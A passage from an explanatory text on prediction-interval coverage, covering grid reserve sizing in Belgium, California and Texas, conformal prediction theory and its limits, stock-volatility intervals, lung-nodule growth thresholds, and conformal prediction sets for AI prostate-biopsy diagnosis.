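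Other countries' fast reserves absorb any remaining imbalance. European rules limit how often an area may rely on its neighbours. Its average imbalance over 15 minutes may fall outside a narrow range in at most 30% of intervals a year, and outside a wider range in at most 5%. In 2018, according to provisional figures, Belgium exceeded the wider range in 614 intervals, well below the limit of 1,752. This count measures the imbalance left after the reserve and all other help had been used, so it does not show that the reserve alone covered 99% of imbalances.

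The limits have since tightened. ENTSO-E's *Load Frequency Control Annual Report 2025* (2026), from the association of European grid operators, gives Belgium's wider range as 153 MW in either direction for 2024 and 127 MW for the second half of 2025. Belgium was not among the three areas that had to explain missed targets for 2025. The Baltic countries had joined the continental grid in February and at first could not use its shared balancing platform. Ukraine and Moldova had lost reserve plants to Russian attacks. Serbia, Montenegro and North Macedonia, which form the third area, sometimes ran short of reserves.

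The Nordic operators considered 99% insufficient for a regional calculation of reserve needs and chose 99.5%, which leaves about 175 quarter-hours a year uncovered. According to *Explanatory document RCC sizing 2026*, published by ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, the operators' analysis showed that values of 99% or less consistently threatened security limits. At 100%, a few extreme events would have inflated the reserve. The right percentage depends partly on how much other help an area can count on.

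### California's 97.5% limits

California's grid operator, CAISO, sets reserves to cover errors in its forecasts of net load, which is demand minus wind and solar production. Other plants must supply the net load, so if demand is 500 MW above forecast and solar output is 700 MW below, they must produce 1,200 MW more than planned.

CAISO uses the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of these errors, which bound a 95% interval. In the real-time market, these quantiles determine how much flexible capacity CAISO tries to buy for changes over the next few minutes. For the day-ahead market, CAISO designed a second product, imbalance reserves, to cover errors between the day-ahead and real-time markets. The 97.5% quantile for each hour sets the upward requirement and the 2.5% quantile sets the downward one, according to ESIG (2024), an association of grid experts.

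An accurate 97.5% limit leaves 219 hours a year uncovered in the upward direction, compared with 88 under Europe's 99% rule. If the 97.5% limit actually covers 95% in that direction, the uncovered hours double to 438.

CAISO originally took its real-time quantiles from histograms of past errors. This method is simple, but it gives a clear day the same margin as a partly cloudy one, when solar output is much harder to predict. In February 2023 CAISO switched to quantile regression, which estimates how a quantile changes with the forecast. To estimate the 97.5% quantile, the regression penalises each megawatt by which an error exceeds the estimate 39 times as heavily as each megawatt by which it falls short.

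The new method first estimates separate limits for demand, wind and solar errors. Adding these limits together would give too large a reserve, because the worst errors rarely occur at the same time. CAISO's *Quantile Regression Approach* therefore combines them as

mosaic = N_H − (L_H − W_H − S_H) + (L_Q − W_Q − S_Q),

where N, L, W and S stand for limits on errors in net load, demand (load), wind and solar. The subscript H marks limits from histograms and Q marks limits from regressions that use the latest forecasts.

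Suppose the histograms give limits of 800 MW for excess demand, 400 MW for missing wind and 700 MW for missing solar. These add up to 1,900 MW, but the histogram of net-load errors gives a limit of only 1,300 MW. Little sun is forecast for the hour, so the regressions lower the solar limit to 300 MW and leave the other two unchanged, which reduces the sum to 1,500 MW. The mosaic value is 1,300 − 1,900 + 1,500 = 900 MW. A final regression converts this value into the reserve requirement using the formula A + B × mosaic + C × mosaic².

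According to its operating manual, CAISO fits a separate final regression for each hour of the day, using the past 180 days and treating weekdays separately from weekends and holidays. Each weekday regression therefore uses fewer than 130 days. If errors within one hour of a day are nearly the same, only about three of those days lie beyond the 97.5% quantile, and they can largely determine the three coefficients A, B and C.

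CAISO also sets upper and lower bounds on the result to keep the market stable and avoid buying too much. The upper bound is most likely to apply when estimated uncertainty is greatest, so it can reduce coverage on those days.

### Similar coverage on average, but not in extreme heat

According to *Flexible Ramping Uncertainty Calculation in the Western Energy Imbalance Market (WEIM)* (Zhou, 2022), CAISO reported that in simulations the new method had similar coverage to the histograms, had a lower average requirement, and followed the actual errors more closely.

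A later comparison, CAISO's *Capturing Net Load Uncertainty* (2023), again found that the new method had comparable coverage and a lower requirement over long periods, this time for decisions about which extra plants to start. But on the most extreme days, when supply was tight, the two methods' coverage differed greatly, and CAISO was concerned about the new method's coverage during extreme heat. It found that other settings could help on such days.

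A smaller reserve with the same average coverage saves money, but the case for it is weaker if the new method moves misses from mild days to hot ones. A miss on a mild spring day does little harm because plenty of plants are idle. During a heatwave, nearly every plant in the region may already be running, so moving misses to hot days raises the total risk even if the number of misses stays the same.

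CAISO's independent Department of Market Monitoring reviewed the method in its first year. Jeong's *Review of the Mosaic Quantile Regression* (2023) examined whether the coefficients were reliable and devoted a chapter to technical errors. A few months earlier, the department had described a separate mistake in how CAISO implemented its new purchasing rules (*Flexible Ramping Product Enhancements Demand Curve Implementation Error*, CAISO, 2023). Even a correct quantile does not ensure the intended coverage if a software error changes the amount bought.

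Utilities in other western states trade in CAISO's real-time market, and CAISO uses the calculation both for its own purchases and to test whether each area brings enough capacity of its own, according to the *Department of Market Monitoring Review of the Mosaic Quantile Regression* (2023). If the requirement is too low, an area can pass the test and then have to rely on its neighbours' reserves.

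In early 2025 CAISO was still testing settings for the day-ahead product, hoping to both raise coverage and lower the requirement. Two alternative ways of choosing the historical sample, both suggested from outside CAISO, gave mixed results. CAISO's *Imbalance Reserves Mosaic Parameter Results and Summary* (2025) shows that coverage in several areas moved away from the 97.5% target. One set of choices may not suit every area, since a desert region with much solar power and a mountain region with much wind have different forecast errors. Researchers have also proposed conformal methods for energy forecasts, which use recent errors to set the width of an interval.

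### Texas, February 2021

Reserves based on ordinary forecast errors protect the grid on ordinary days. For rare emergencies, operators also publish scenarios of bad cases, without estimating how likely they are. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, published several before the winter of 2020–21. The most extreme combined very high demand with many plant failures.

In mid-February 2021 a winter storm brought severe cold to the whole state. Demand for heating rose while power plants, gas wells and pipelines froze.

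| | ERCOT's extreme scenario | February 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak demand | about 67,200 MW | about 76,800 MW (estimate without power cuts) |
| Plants out of service | about 14,000 MW | 34,000 MW (average over two days) |

The University of Texas's Energy Institute put the error in peak demand at about 9,600 MW, or 14%. The error in lost generation was about twice as large. The average loss was nearly half of the state's record winter demand, according to the official inquiry, FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021). Operators in Texas and neighbouring states cut off customers using up to 23,418 MW, the largest such cut in US history.

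ERCOT's preliminary count, reported in T&D World's *ERCOT Files Preliminary Report with Texas Regulators on February Extreme Weather Event*, was that 51,173 MW of capacity was unavailable at the worst moment, on the morning of 16 February. Weather directly caused 54% of this, equipment problems 14% and fuel shortages 12%. Another 15% had been out of service before the storm.

Texas is an example of people relying on the end of a range as if it were the worst that could happen. ERCOT's scenario had no stated probability, so nobody could check it against past winters or decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable. It also had no nominal coverage, so the storm is not evidence that it undercovered. Even an accurate 95% limit on a winter's worst conditions would be exceeded about once in 20 winters.

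The storm also shows how a model can go wrong by treating failures as independent. Suppose a grid has 100 plants of 500 MW each. In 19 winters out of 20, each plant has a 10% chance of being out of service at the peak. In the other winter, extreme cold raises the chance to 50%. The average chance is 12%. An analyst who uses it and assumes independent failures expects to lose 6,000 MW, with a standard deviation of about 1,600 MW, and sets a 99% limit of about 9,800 MW. In the cold winter, the average loss is 25,000 MW. The limit covers about 95% of winters instead of 99%, and losses that exceed it usually do so by about 15,000 MW.

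Demand and plant failures are linked in the same way. If each has a 5% chance of exceeding its limit in a given winter, both will do so in one winter in 400 when they are independent, but as often as one in 20 when the same cold causes both.

Texas changed its scenarios after the storm. ERCOT's assessment for the following winter included a case with demand similar to the storm's, extreme plant failures and very low renewable output, in which the grid would again have run short (The Moultrie Observer, *Several reports find Texas electric grid not ready for another winter storm*, 2021).

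### What an extra megawatt is worth

As with the depot's stock, the right size for a reserve depends on what a shortage costs. An operator pays for reserve every hour, but at 99% coverage it needs the last megawatt in only about 1% of hours. That megawatt is therefore worth buying if an uncovered megawatt-hour costs more than 100 times the hourly price. De Vos and colleagues give past Belgian prices of €2.50 to €5.50 per megawatt per hour for manually activated reserve, the slower type of restoration reserve. At those prices, each level of coverage implies a break-even cost for an uncovered megawatt-hour.

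| Coverage in one direction | Implied cost at €2.50 | Implied cost at €5.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | €83 | €183 |
| 97.5% | €100 | €220 |
| 99% | €250 | €550 |
| 99.9% | €2,500 | €5,500 |

The same prices give a rough cost for undercoverage. Suppose Belgium sized its reserve against shortages from forecast errors alone, and those errors were normally distributed with the 2018 standard deviation of 153.5 MW. A true 99% limit would be 357 MW. If the operator's limit covered only 97%, it would be 289 MW, and about 11,000 more megawatt-hours a year would go uncovered. Adding the missing 68 MW would cost €1.5–3.3 million a year, or about €136–300 for each extra megawatt-hour covered. Correcting the limit would be worthwhile if an uncovered megawatt-hour cost more than that.

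De Vos and colleagues estimated that sizing reserves daily with machine learning would save Belgium €2.5–3.0 million a year in reserve payments, while the system would cost about €0.9–1.1 million. But if the machine-learning quantiles are inaccurate and the smaller reserve covers a lower share of forecast errors, part of the saving comes from taking on more risk.

The cost of a shortage varies far more than the cost of reserve. In Belgium, an uncovered megawatt-hour usually means an expensive purchase or help from a neighbour. In Texas, officials had attributed 210 deaths to the storm by July 2021, and the state comptroller estimated the damage from the storm and the grid failure at $80–130 billion. Even if the power cuts had stayed at their 23,418 MW peak for six days, the lower estimate would come to nearly $24,000 per megawatt-hour. The cold itself caused some of that damage, but the figure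 is more than 30 times the highest cost implied by a 99% limit in the table, €550 (about $660 at the time).

At such a cost, coverage well above 99% would be worth paying for if the extra reserve worked when needed, but in Texas much of it might not have. ERCOT normally aimed to keep at least 2,300 MW of spare capacity, about a fifteenth of the average loss during the storm. Additional gas plants without protection from the cold could have frozen too. Texas needed plants and fuel supplies that could withstand the weather more than a larger reserve of the same kind.

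## Conformal prediction: a guarantee of average coverage

Banks and grid operators often set limits at a quantile of past losses or forecast errors, without proof that the next outcome will fall within them. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their colleagues developed conformal prediction in the late 1990s. It also uses past errors, but its intervals are proven to contain the next outcome with at least the claimed probability. This guarantee holds even if the forecasting model is poor and the distribution of its errors is unknown. It requires one assumption about the data and applies only to average coverage.

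### The recipe

The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Fit a forecasting model to one part of the data.
2. Forecast the cases in the other part, called the calibration set, and record the absolute error of each forecast.
3. Sort the n errors from smallest to largest. For a nominal coverage of 1 − α, take the error whose place in the list is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
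4. Use that error as the half-width of the interval around each new forecast.

If the depot has 99 calibration days and wants 95% coverage, it uses the 95th smallest error, because 0.95 × (99 + 1) = 95. If that error is 210 units, a forecast of 1,000 units gets an interval from 790 to 1,210.

The n + 1 raises the quantile slightly, which matters most in small samples. With 20 calibration days, an analyst who took the ordinary 95% quantile would use the 19th smallest error, and the interval would cover a new outcome with probability 19/21, or 90.5%. Under the conformal rule, the analyst would use the 20th, which raises the probability to 20/21, or 95.2%. With fewer than 19 days, the required rank exceeds the number of errors, so the only valid 95% interval is the whole number line. A finite 99% interval requires at least 99 days.

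The basic recipe gives every case an interval of the same width. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes two ways to vary it. An analyst can divide each calibration error by the model's estimate of the spread for that case, then multiply the chosen quantile of these scaled errors by the estimated spread for the new case. Alternatively, the model can estimate the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles directly. The analyst then measures how far each calibration outcome lies outside that band, counting outcomes inside it as negative distances, and moves both ends outward by the chosen quantile of these distances, or inward if it is negative. The coverage guarantee holds for any such measure of error, but a bad measure produces intervals too wide to use.

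### Why coverage is at least 95%

Conformal prediction assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Because the model is trained on separate data, its errors on these cases are exchangeable too.

If no two of the 100 errors (the 99 calibration errors and the new one) are equal, then by exchangeability the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The interval contains the outcome if and only if the new error is smaller than the 95th smallest calibration error. This happens when at most 94 calibration errors are smaller than the new one, which means its rank is 95 or lower. The probability that the interval contains the outcome is therefore exactly 95/100.

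For other sample sizes, rounding up can raise coverage above the nominal level, but by at most 1/(n + 1). Ties between errors can raise it further but never lower it. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, because a poor model makes larger errors and so gets wider intervals.

However, the calibration set must be used only for calibration. According to an exercise in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, the guarantee fails if the analyst also uses the calibration errors to choose the better of two models, because the chosen model's advantage is partly luck.

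### The coverage of one deployed system

The 95% is an average over all the calibration sets the depot might have drawn. The depot draws only one set, fixes the interval's half-width at 210 units and uses that width for months. If those 99 days happened to be easy to forecast, the interval is too narrow every day.

If the cases are independent and the errors are continuous, the true coverage of such a system follows a Beta distribution, a family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1. Its parameters are (1 − α)(n + 1) and α(n + 1), which gives Beta(95, 5) for the depot. The mean is 95%, and the standard deviation is √(0.95 × 0.05/101), or 2.2 percentage points. If many depots used this procedure with 99 days each, about 44% would have true coverage below 95%, and 2.5% would have true coverage below 90%.

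More calibration data narrows the spread. *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024) recommends about 1,000 cases at the 90% level, which puts true coverage between 88% and 92% about 96% of the time. Measuring coverage on a finite test set adds a second source of chance variation, as *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) points out. If the depot checks its interval on 100 new days, the measured coverage has a standard deviation of 3.1 percentage points around 95%, rather than 2.2.

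A user who wants more than an average guarantee can ask for a stated level of confidence that the one deployed system reaches 95% coverage. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gives the condition, which requires choosing a larger error from the list. With 99 cases, choosing the 98th smallest error gives true coverage of at least 95% with 96% confidence. Engineers have long used the same idea, which they call tolerance intervals.

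### Why nobody can guarantee 95% for every case

Averaging over cases is harder to avoid than averaging over calibration sets. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. Her ranges could be right for 95% of all patients but wrong for every patient under 25.

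The obvious remedy, guaranteeing 95% coverage for each exact combination of characteristics, is impossible in any useful sense. Vovk proved this by building on a result in Lei and Wasserman's *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012). The theorem applies to methods that must work with a finite sample, whatever the distribution of the data, when a characteristic varies continuously, so that no exact value has a positive probability. For almost every combination, a method with this guarantee must then give an infinitely long interval at least 95% of the time.

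The argument compares two possible worlds. In both, a method has learned from 1,000 patients and must issue an interval for a new patient whose blood pressure is exactly 131.7. The worlds differ only in that, in the second, patients within a tiny band around 131.7 respond to the drug completely differently. If the band is narrow enough, the sample of 1,000 will almost certainly include nobody from it. The data then look the same in both worlds, so the method issues the same interval. To be valid in the second world, that interval must contain the unusual responses, which could lie anywhere. The forecaster described earlier, who issues either the whole number line or the empty set, meets this requirement, and the theorem allows few alternatives.

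Barber and her colleagues considered a weaker requirement of 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. Issuing 99.5% intervals is a crude way to meet it. Even if all the misses fall in a single tenth of the population, the miss rate there is 0.5%/10% = 5%. For normal errors, these intervals are 43% wider than 95% intervals, and they need at least 199 calibration cases. Barber and her colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better if the groups may be any sets, since the requirement then applies even to a group made up of the patients who are hardest to predict.

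Useful guarantees are possible for groups chosen in advance. Vovk shows that if the analyst runs the recipe separately within each group, coverage reaches the nominal level in every group. Lei and Wasserman divide the range of characteristics into small regions and do the same for each region. Each group or region needs enough data of its own. If the depot splits its 99 days into ten groups, each has about ten days, too few for any finite 95% interval.

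When groups overlap, Barber and colleagues calculate a half-width for each group and give every case the widest half-width among its groups. The resulting intervals are nearly the best possible of their kind as long as the collection of groups is simple relative to the amount of data. One natural collection has a group for every patient and every distance, containing all patients within that distance of that patient. This collection is simple enough with a handful of characteristics and thousands of patients. If there are more than twice as many characteristics as patients, the crude solution is again about the best available.

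Assumptions about the data can partly make up for missing cases. Lei and Wasserman show that if outcomes change smoothly with the characteristics, their intervals approach correct coverage for every individual value as the sample grows. A user with a fixed sample can't tell from this result how close the intervals already are. Aiming at the conditional mean or median instead of a single outcome doesn't help either. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) cites similar impossibility results for both.

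### When conditions change

The proof assumes that the new case comes from the same distribution as the calibration cases. If the standard deviation of normally distributed errors doubles after calibration, a 95% interval covers only 67% of outcomes, and a larger calibration set does not help. Mai and Kang's conformal intervals lost coverage in this way after Vietnam's admissions reform.

Weighting the calibration errors can restore coverage when only the mix of cases has changed. Suppose the depot's calibration set has 80 weekdays and 20 weekend days, but from now on it will serve equal numbers of each. The analyst gives each weekday error a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each weekend error a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. She then adds an infinitely large error with the new day's weight, which replaces the n + 1 in the ordinary recipe, and takes a weighted quantile. Coverage is again at least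 95% on average, but because the weights are uneven, the 100 days provide only about as much information as 64 equally weighted ones.

Reweighting assumes that weekdays and weekends are each as predictable as before, and it requires the analyst to know the new mix or estimate it well. It probably would not have helped the intake forecasts, because the reform changed how many students enrolled in the same kinds of programme.

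Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a method in 2021 that makes no assumption about how the data change. After each outcome, the forecaster adjusts the miss rate used to set the next interval:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

Here α is the target miss rate, α_t is the rate used for forecast t, err_t is 1 after a miss and 0 after a success, and γ sets the step size. When α is 0.05, a miss lowers α_t by 0.95γ, which widens the next interval. A success raises α_t by 0.05γ, so 19 successes cancel one miss.

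Adding up the steps over T forecasts gives

average miss rate = α + (α_1 − α_{T+1})/(γT).

The rate α_t stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Once it reaches zero, the interval is the whole number line and cannot miss, and once it reaches one, the interval is empty and must miss. Because α_t is bounded, the last term shrinks toward zero as T grows, so the average miss rate approaches 5% for any sequence of outcomes, even one that an opponent has chosen.

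A larger step size tightens the guarantee but makes the intervals react more sharply to each miss. With γ = 0.05 and a starting rate of 0.05, the average miss rate over 1,000 forecasts is certain to be within 2 points of the target. But with 99 calibration errors, a single miss at the start makes the next three intervals infinitely wide. With γ = 0.005, the same miss only moves the half-width from the 95th smallest error to the 96th, but the average miss rate after 1,000 forecasts is only guaranteed to be within 19 points of the target, which is too loose to be much use.

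Misses can also cluster even when long-run average coverage is correct. Suppose the forecaster uses γ = 0.005 with a large, fixed calibration set, and the spread of normal errors suddenly doubles. About ten of the next 37 outcomes will fall outside their intervals, instead of the roughly two expected at 95% coverage. By then α_t has fallen to 0.01, and one outcome in five still falls outside. The method later restores the average by producing intervals that are wider than necessary, but this doesn't help a bank that has already lost money or a grid that has already run short of power. The correction also starts later if outcomes arrive with a delay.

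### Coverage and width on four stock indices

Most real forecasts depart from exchangeability, so in practice it matters how much a conformal adjustment helps without it. Parrella and Wu used such an adjustment to widen their intervals for stock-index volatility over the next 5 or 20 trading days. For each past forecast, they measured how far the outcome lay outside its 95% interval, as a share of the interval's width, and counted zero if it lay inside. They then extended both ends of the new interval by the 95% quantile of those shares.

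Both models combine GARCH with a neural network. One estimates the average return from the most recent days, and the other estimates it from a regression on past returns and surprises. The last column below shows how much wider the intervals would have needed to be for 95% coverage, estimated with the normal rule from the earlier comparison of forecasts.

| Average return | Random shocks | Coverage before | Coverage after | Width added | Width needed |
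|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent days | Normal | 91.1% | 92.0% | 4% | 15% |
| Recent days | Past errors | 91.9% | 92.5% | 2% | 12% |
| Regression | Normal | 85.6% | 87.4% | 12% | 34% |
| Regression | Past errors | 87.7% | 88.6% | 7% | 27% |

The adjustment always helped, but it provided only about a fifth to a third of the extra width needed. These fractions are averages over 16 combinations of index, horizon and length of history. In the worst combination, coverage for the regression model with normal shocks rose only from 75.4% to 77.1%.

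Parrella and Wu acknowledge that the usual guarantee does not apply to their intervals. The past outcomes overlap, since two 20-day periods that start a day apart share 19 days. Parrella and Wu also measured the errors on days the model had already been fitted to, so the errors were probably too small. A stricter version would refit the model for each past forecast and space the forecasts out, but that would take far more computing and leave fewer errors to calibrate with.

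### Correct coverage and poor decisions

Even a conformal interval with exactly the right coverage can be a bad basis for a decision. Suppose the depot's orders have a standard deviation of 50 units on half the days and 200 on the rest, and the manager knows in advance which kind of day is coming. As before, a missing unit costs $39 and a surplus unit costs $1, so the best stock level is the 97.5% quantile.

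A constant-width conformal limit with 97.5% coverage lies 329 units above every forecast. Outcomes almost never exceed it on steady days but exceed it on 5% of variable days, and the average cost is $413 a day. Limits that adapt to the day lie 98 units above the forecast on steady days and 392 units above it on variable days. They also cover 97.5% of outcomes but cost $292 a day, a difference the coverage guarantee does not reflect. Allen and colleagues note that researchers commonly compare valid methods by average width, which can miss differences that show up in the interval score.

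The standard recipe ranks absolute errors, ignoring their sign, so all its misses may fall on the more harmful side. A depot that cares about shortages should instead rank the signed errors, demand minus forecast, and add the 98th smallest of 99 to the forecast to get a 97.5% upper limit. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* shows how to calibrate each end of an interval separately, so that neither side exceeds its allotted share of misses.

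Conformal risk control goes further by replacing the count of misses with a loss that the user chooses. The loss must never increase as the safety margin grows, and it must have a known maximum, B. The analyst picks the smallest margin for which

(n × average calibration loss + B)/(n + 1)

is within the user's budget. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, this is the standard recipe. Suppose instead that the depot wants to be short by no more than one unit a day on average, has 999 calibration days and can never be short by more than 500 units. It needs a margin that would have kept the average shortage on the calibration days to about 0.5 units. The other half of the budget covers the possibility that the new day is the worst yet.

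This guarantee also holds only on average and requires exchangeability, so it can fail in the same ways as the coverage guarantee. It limits only the shortage. The cost of surplus stock rises with the margin, so the rule can't control the total cost, and the manager must still decide how much to spend on avoiding shortages.

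## Medical screening: growth limits, AI diagnosis and patients the average hides

Doctors often rely on intervals for values that nobody observes directly, whereas a bank learns every evening whether its loss exceeded the limit. A scanner estimates the volume of a spot on the lung, or a fingertip sensor estimates an oxygen level, and the true value remains unknown unless someone makes a better measurement. The interval around such a reading is a measurement interval, which describes how far off the instrument may be now, unlike a forecast interval, which describes what may happen later.

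Checking the coverage of a measurement interval requires a special study, such as one that repeats a scan on the same day or compares a sensor reading with a blood test. Hospitals therefore don't keep a daily record of misses as banks do, and an interval with too little coverage can stay in use for decades.

### The 25% rule for lung nodules

CT scans of the lungs often show nodules, small spots that are usually harmless but occasionally cancerous. Growth is a strong sign of cancer, so screening programmes scan a doubtful nodule again after a few months. Software outlines the nodule on each scan and calculates its volume. The two volumes differ even if the nodule has not changed, mainly because the software outlines it slightly differently each time.

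Researchers measure the error in nodule volume measurements by scanning people twice within minutes, so the nodules have no time to grow. Gietema, Schaefer-Prokop and colleagues (2007), in *Pulmonary Nodules*, did this with 20 patients whose cancer had spread to their lungs. The patients got off the table between scans. For 218 nodules, about 3 to 10 mm across, the 95% limits for the difference in volume were −21.2% and +23.8%. These limits are a prediction interval for the second measurement of an unchanged nodule. If the second volume is above the upper limit, radiologists conclude that the nodule has probably grown.

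NELSON, a Dutch-Belgian screening trial with 15,523 participants, defined growth as an increase of 25% or more. *Nodule management protocol of the NELSON randomized lung cancer screening trial* (Xu, Gietema and colleagues, 2006) describes the follow-up for people with a medium-sized nodule, who had another scan after three to four months. If the nodule had grown by that much, doctors had to obtain a tissue diagnosis, by needle or surgery.

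Bartlett, Kemp and colleagues (2021), in *Defining growth in small pulmonary nodules using volumetry*, trace the 25% limit to repeat-scan studies. The trial's protocol predates the 2007 paper, but Wormanns and colleagues had already found limits of about ±21% in 2004. The British Thoracic Society's guidelines also use 25%.

The share of stable nodules that cross the limit depends on the spread of the measurement error. If errors in the measured change are normal and centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 12.8%, the limit is 1.95 standard deviations above zero and 2.5% of stable nodules cross it. If the standard deviation is 20%, the share rises to 10.6%. Among 1,000 people with one stable nodule each, 106 would then be wrongly found to have a growing nodule, instead of 25.

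Many people have several nodules, and doctors base the next step on the most suspicious one. If the measurement errors are independent, someone with five stable nodules has a 12% chance of at least one false alarm at the smaller spread and a 43% chance at the larger one. But a shallow breath may affect all five measurements at once, which would make the true chances somewhat lower.

### Round nodules and irregular ones

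Gietema and colleagues found that nodule shape mattered most. The software outlined all 106 spherical nodules completely but left out part of each of the other 112. The last column below estimates how many stable nodules would appear to grow by 25%, assuming normally distributed errors. The study expressed each difference between two volumes as a percentage of their average, so a 25% rise over the first volume is 22.2% on its scale.

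| Nodules | 95% limits | Stable nodules that appear to grow by 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Spherical | −11.9% to +12.4% | 0.02% |
| Not spherical or with irregular edges | −26.8% to +30.0% | 7.8% |
| All | −21.2% to +23.8% | 3.4% |

The limits for all nodules cover practically every spherical nodule but only about 88% of irregular ones, so almost all the false alarms occur in people with irregular nodules. Radiologists also regard spiky edges as a sign of cancer, so the software is least precise on some of the nodules that worry them most. Gietema and colleagues proposed separate limits of 15% for spherical nodules and 30% for irregular ones.

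The figures are less certain than 218 nodules would suggest. One patient had 62 of them, and four of the 20 patients had none.

### Software, scan settings and heartbeats

Guedes Pinto, Penha and colleagues (2023), in *Factors influencing the outcome of volumetry tools for pulmonary nodule analysis*, reviewed 137 studies of what changes a measured volume. Only 16 of them reported the error between scans in a form that shows whether it could pass for growth. These are some of their results:

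| What was compared | 95% limits for the difference |
|---|---|
| Repeat scans, most consistent of six software packages | ±13.1% |
| Repeat scans, least consistent of the six | ±20.8% |
| Standard and very low radiation dose, nodules of 10 mm or more | −18.6% to +21.4% |
| Standard and very low radiation dose, nodules under 10 mm | −28.5% to +33.1% |
| Breathing in and breathing out, patients with emphysema | −24.1% to +39.1% |
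| Heart contracted and heart relaxed | −47.0% to +52.3% |

The two software packages at the top measured the same 89 nodules, so a clinic's choice of software alone can change the spread by more than half. The last two rows compare the extremes of breathing and of the heartbeat. Screening clinics ask everyone to breathe in, which removes most of the breathing effect, but a scan that isn't timed to the heartbeat may capture the heart at any point in its cycle.

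The scanner's manufacturer also made a measurable difference, but only for nodules too small to need follow-up. *Development of a lung nodule volumetry tool for quality assurance assessment*, a 2026 study, found high variability in 3 mm nodules regardless of the settings used to turn scan data into images.

Radiologists also disagree about whether a nodule has grown. In *Determination of the optimum definition of growth evaluation for indeterminate pulmonary nodules*, two radiologists measured 14 nodules. They agreed on 12 when growth meant a 25% rise in volume, but on only nine when it meant a rise of more than 1.5 mm in diameter.

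### False growth and missed cancer

False growth can lead to a needle in the lung or an operation for someone who is healthy. A programme with noisy measurements could avoid this by raising the limit, but it would then miss more cancers. A tumour that doubles in volume every 200 days grows by 37% in three months, and one that doubles every 400 days grows by 17%. With normal errors, the three-month scan would flag these shares:

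| Standard deviation of error | Growth limit | Stable nodules flagged | Tumours doubling in 400 days flagged | Tumours doubling in 200 days flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.8% | 25% | 2.5% | 27% | 83% |
| 20% | 25% | 10.6% | 35% | 73% |
| 20% | 39% | 2.6% | 14% | 46% |

Raising the limit to 39% brings false alarms back to their original level, but more than half of the faster-growing tumours are then classed as stable. They will be larger at the next scan, and some may have spread. Only better measurement can reduce both kinds of error at the same scan interval.

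NELSON's results suggest that its rules missed few cancers. According to *Management of lung nodules detected by volume CT scanning* (2009), the chance of finding lung cancer was 1 in 1,000 one year after a negative first round and 3 in 1,000 after two years. The rules also led to few needless tests. *Recommendations for Implementing Lung Cancer Screening with Low-Dose Computed Tomography in Europe* compares NELSON with a large US trial that treated every nodule of 4 mm or more as suspicious. The US trial recalled 27% of participants, and 3.8% of those recalled had cancer. In NELSON, 2.6% had a positive first result, and 36% of those had cancer. Much of this improvement came from measuring volume and adding a middle category of nodules to scan again, so it does not show that 25% was the best growth limit.

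### Should the limit be 15%?

Bartlett and colleagues repeated the experiment using newer equipment and nodules more typical of screening. They scanned people without known cancer twice and measured 100 nodules of about 30 to 150 mm³ in 41 of them. Although most nodules had irregular edges, the error was only about 15.5% in either direction. They concluded that a 15% increase may be real growth.

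Under the current rule, a nodule of 130 mm³ that grows by 15–24% in three months counts as stable and is not scanned again until 12 months. In the model, this could delay further tests by up to six months. It caused no delay for nodules of 80 mm³ or less, because they would still be too small for further tests at 12 months.

With the error measured in that study, lowering the limit from 25% to 15% would raise the share of stable nodules wrongly classed as growing from about 0.4% to 5%. With an error of 12.8%, the share at the lower limit would be 12%. Australia's national programme, which began in July 2025, kept the 25% limit for this reason. *Rationale for the Nodule Management Protocol* (McCusker, Ellis and colleagues, 2026) points out that everyone in the British study had both scans on one machine, and that the same radiologists measured them with the same software. A national programme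 has many machines and readers. The Australian argument is sound as long as clinics differ that much, but it also means that patients at the most consistent clinics get a limit designed for less consistent ones.

European chest radiologists chose growth limits that depend on the time between scans. *Aggressiveness-guided nodule management for lung cancer screening in Europe* (Prokop, Schaefer-Prokop and colleagues, 2025) assumes a measurement error of 15% for well-outlined nodules. The radiologists want to avoid testing nodules that take 600 days or more to double, since these are usually benign or slow to cause harm. A nodule that doubles in 600 days grows by only 11% in three months, less than the measurement error. The paper therefore recommends tests at three months only if the calculated doubling time is below 250 days (about 29% growth). The limit is 400 days at six months (37% growth)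 and 500 days at a year (66%).

A longer wait makes real growth easier to tell from measurement error, but it also gives a fast tumour more time to grow. Three months is often too short to detect growth. McCusker and colleagues cite a study of 76 cancers found by screening, of which only 7% had grown measurably after three months. A "stable" result at that point is therefore weak evidence that a nodule is not cancerous, however accurate the 95% limits are.

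### Prostate biopsies and lists of possible diagnoses

A model that predicts a category instead of a number can give a prediction set, the counterpart of a prediction interval. In diagnosis, the set lists possible diagnoses and should include the right one with a stated probability. *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* (Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues, 2022) applied prediction sets to an AI system that looks for cancer in images of prostate tissue. The system makes a diagnosis if the set contains only "benign" or only "cancer", but a pathologist has to decide if it contains both.

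The images came from a Swedish screening trial. The team trained the AI on 6,951 biopsies and calibrated it on another 837, treating benign and cancerous tissue separately so that the coverage guarantee would hold for each. The team then tested it on 794 biopsies from 123 other men, with a nominal coverage of 99.9%.

| | AI alone | AI with prediction sets |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers called benign (of 354) | 10 | 1 |
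| Benign biopsies called cancer (of 440) | 4 | 0 |
| Biopsies left to a pathologist (of 794) | 0 | 175 (22%) |

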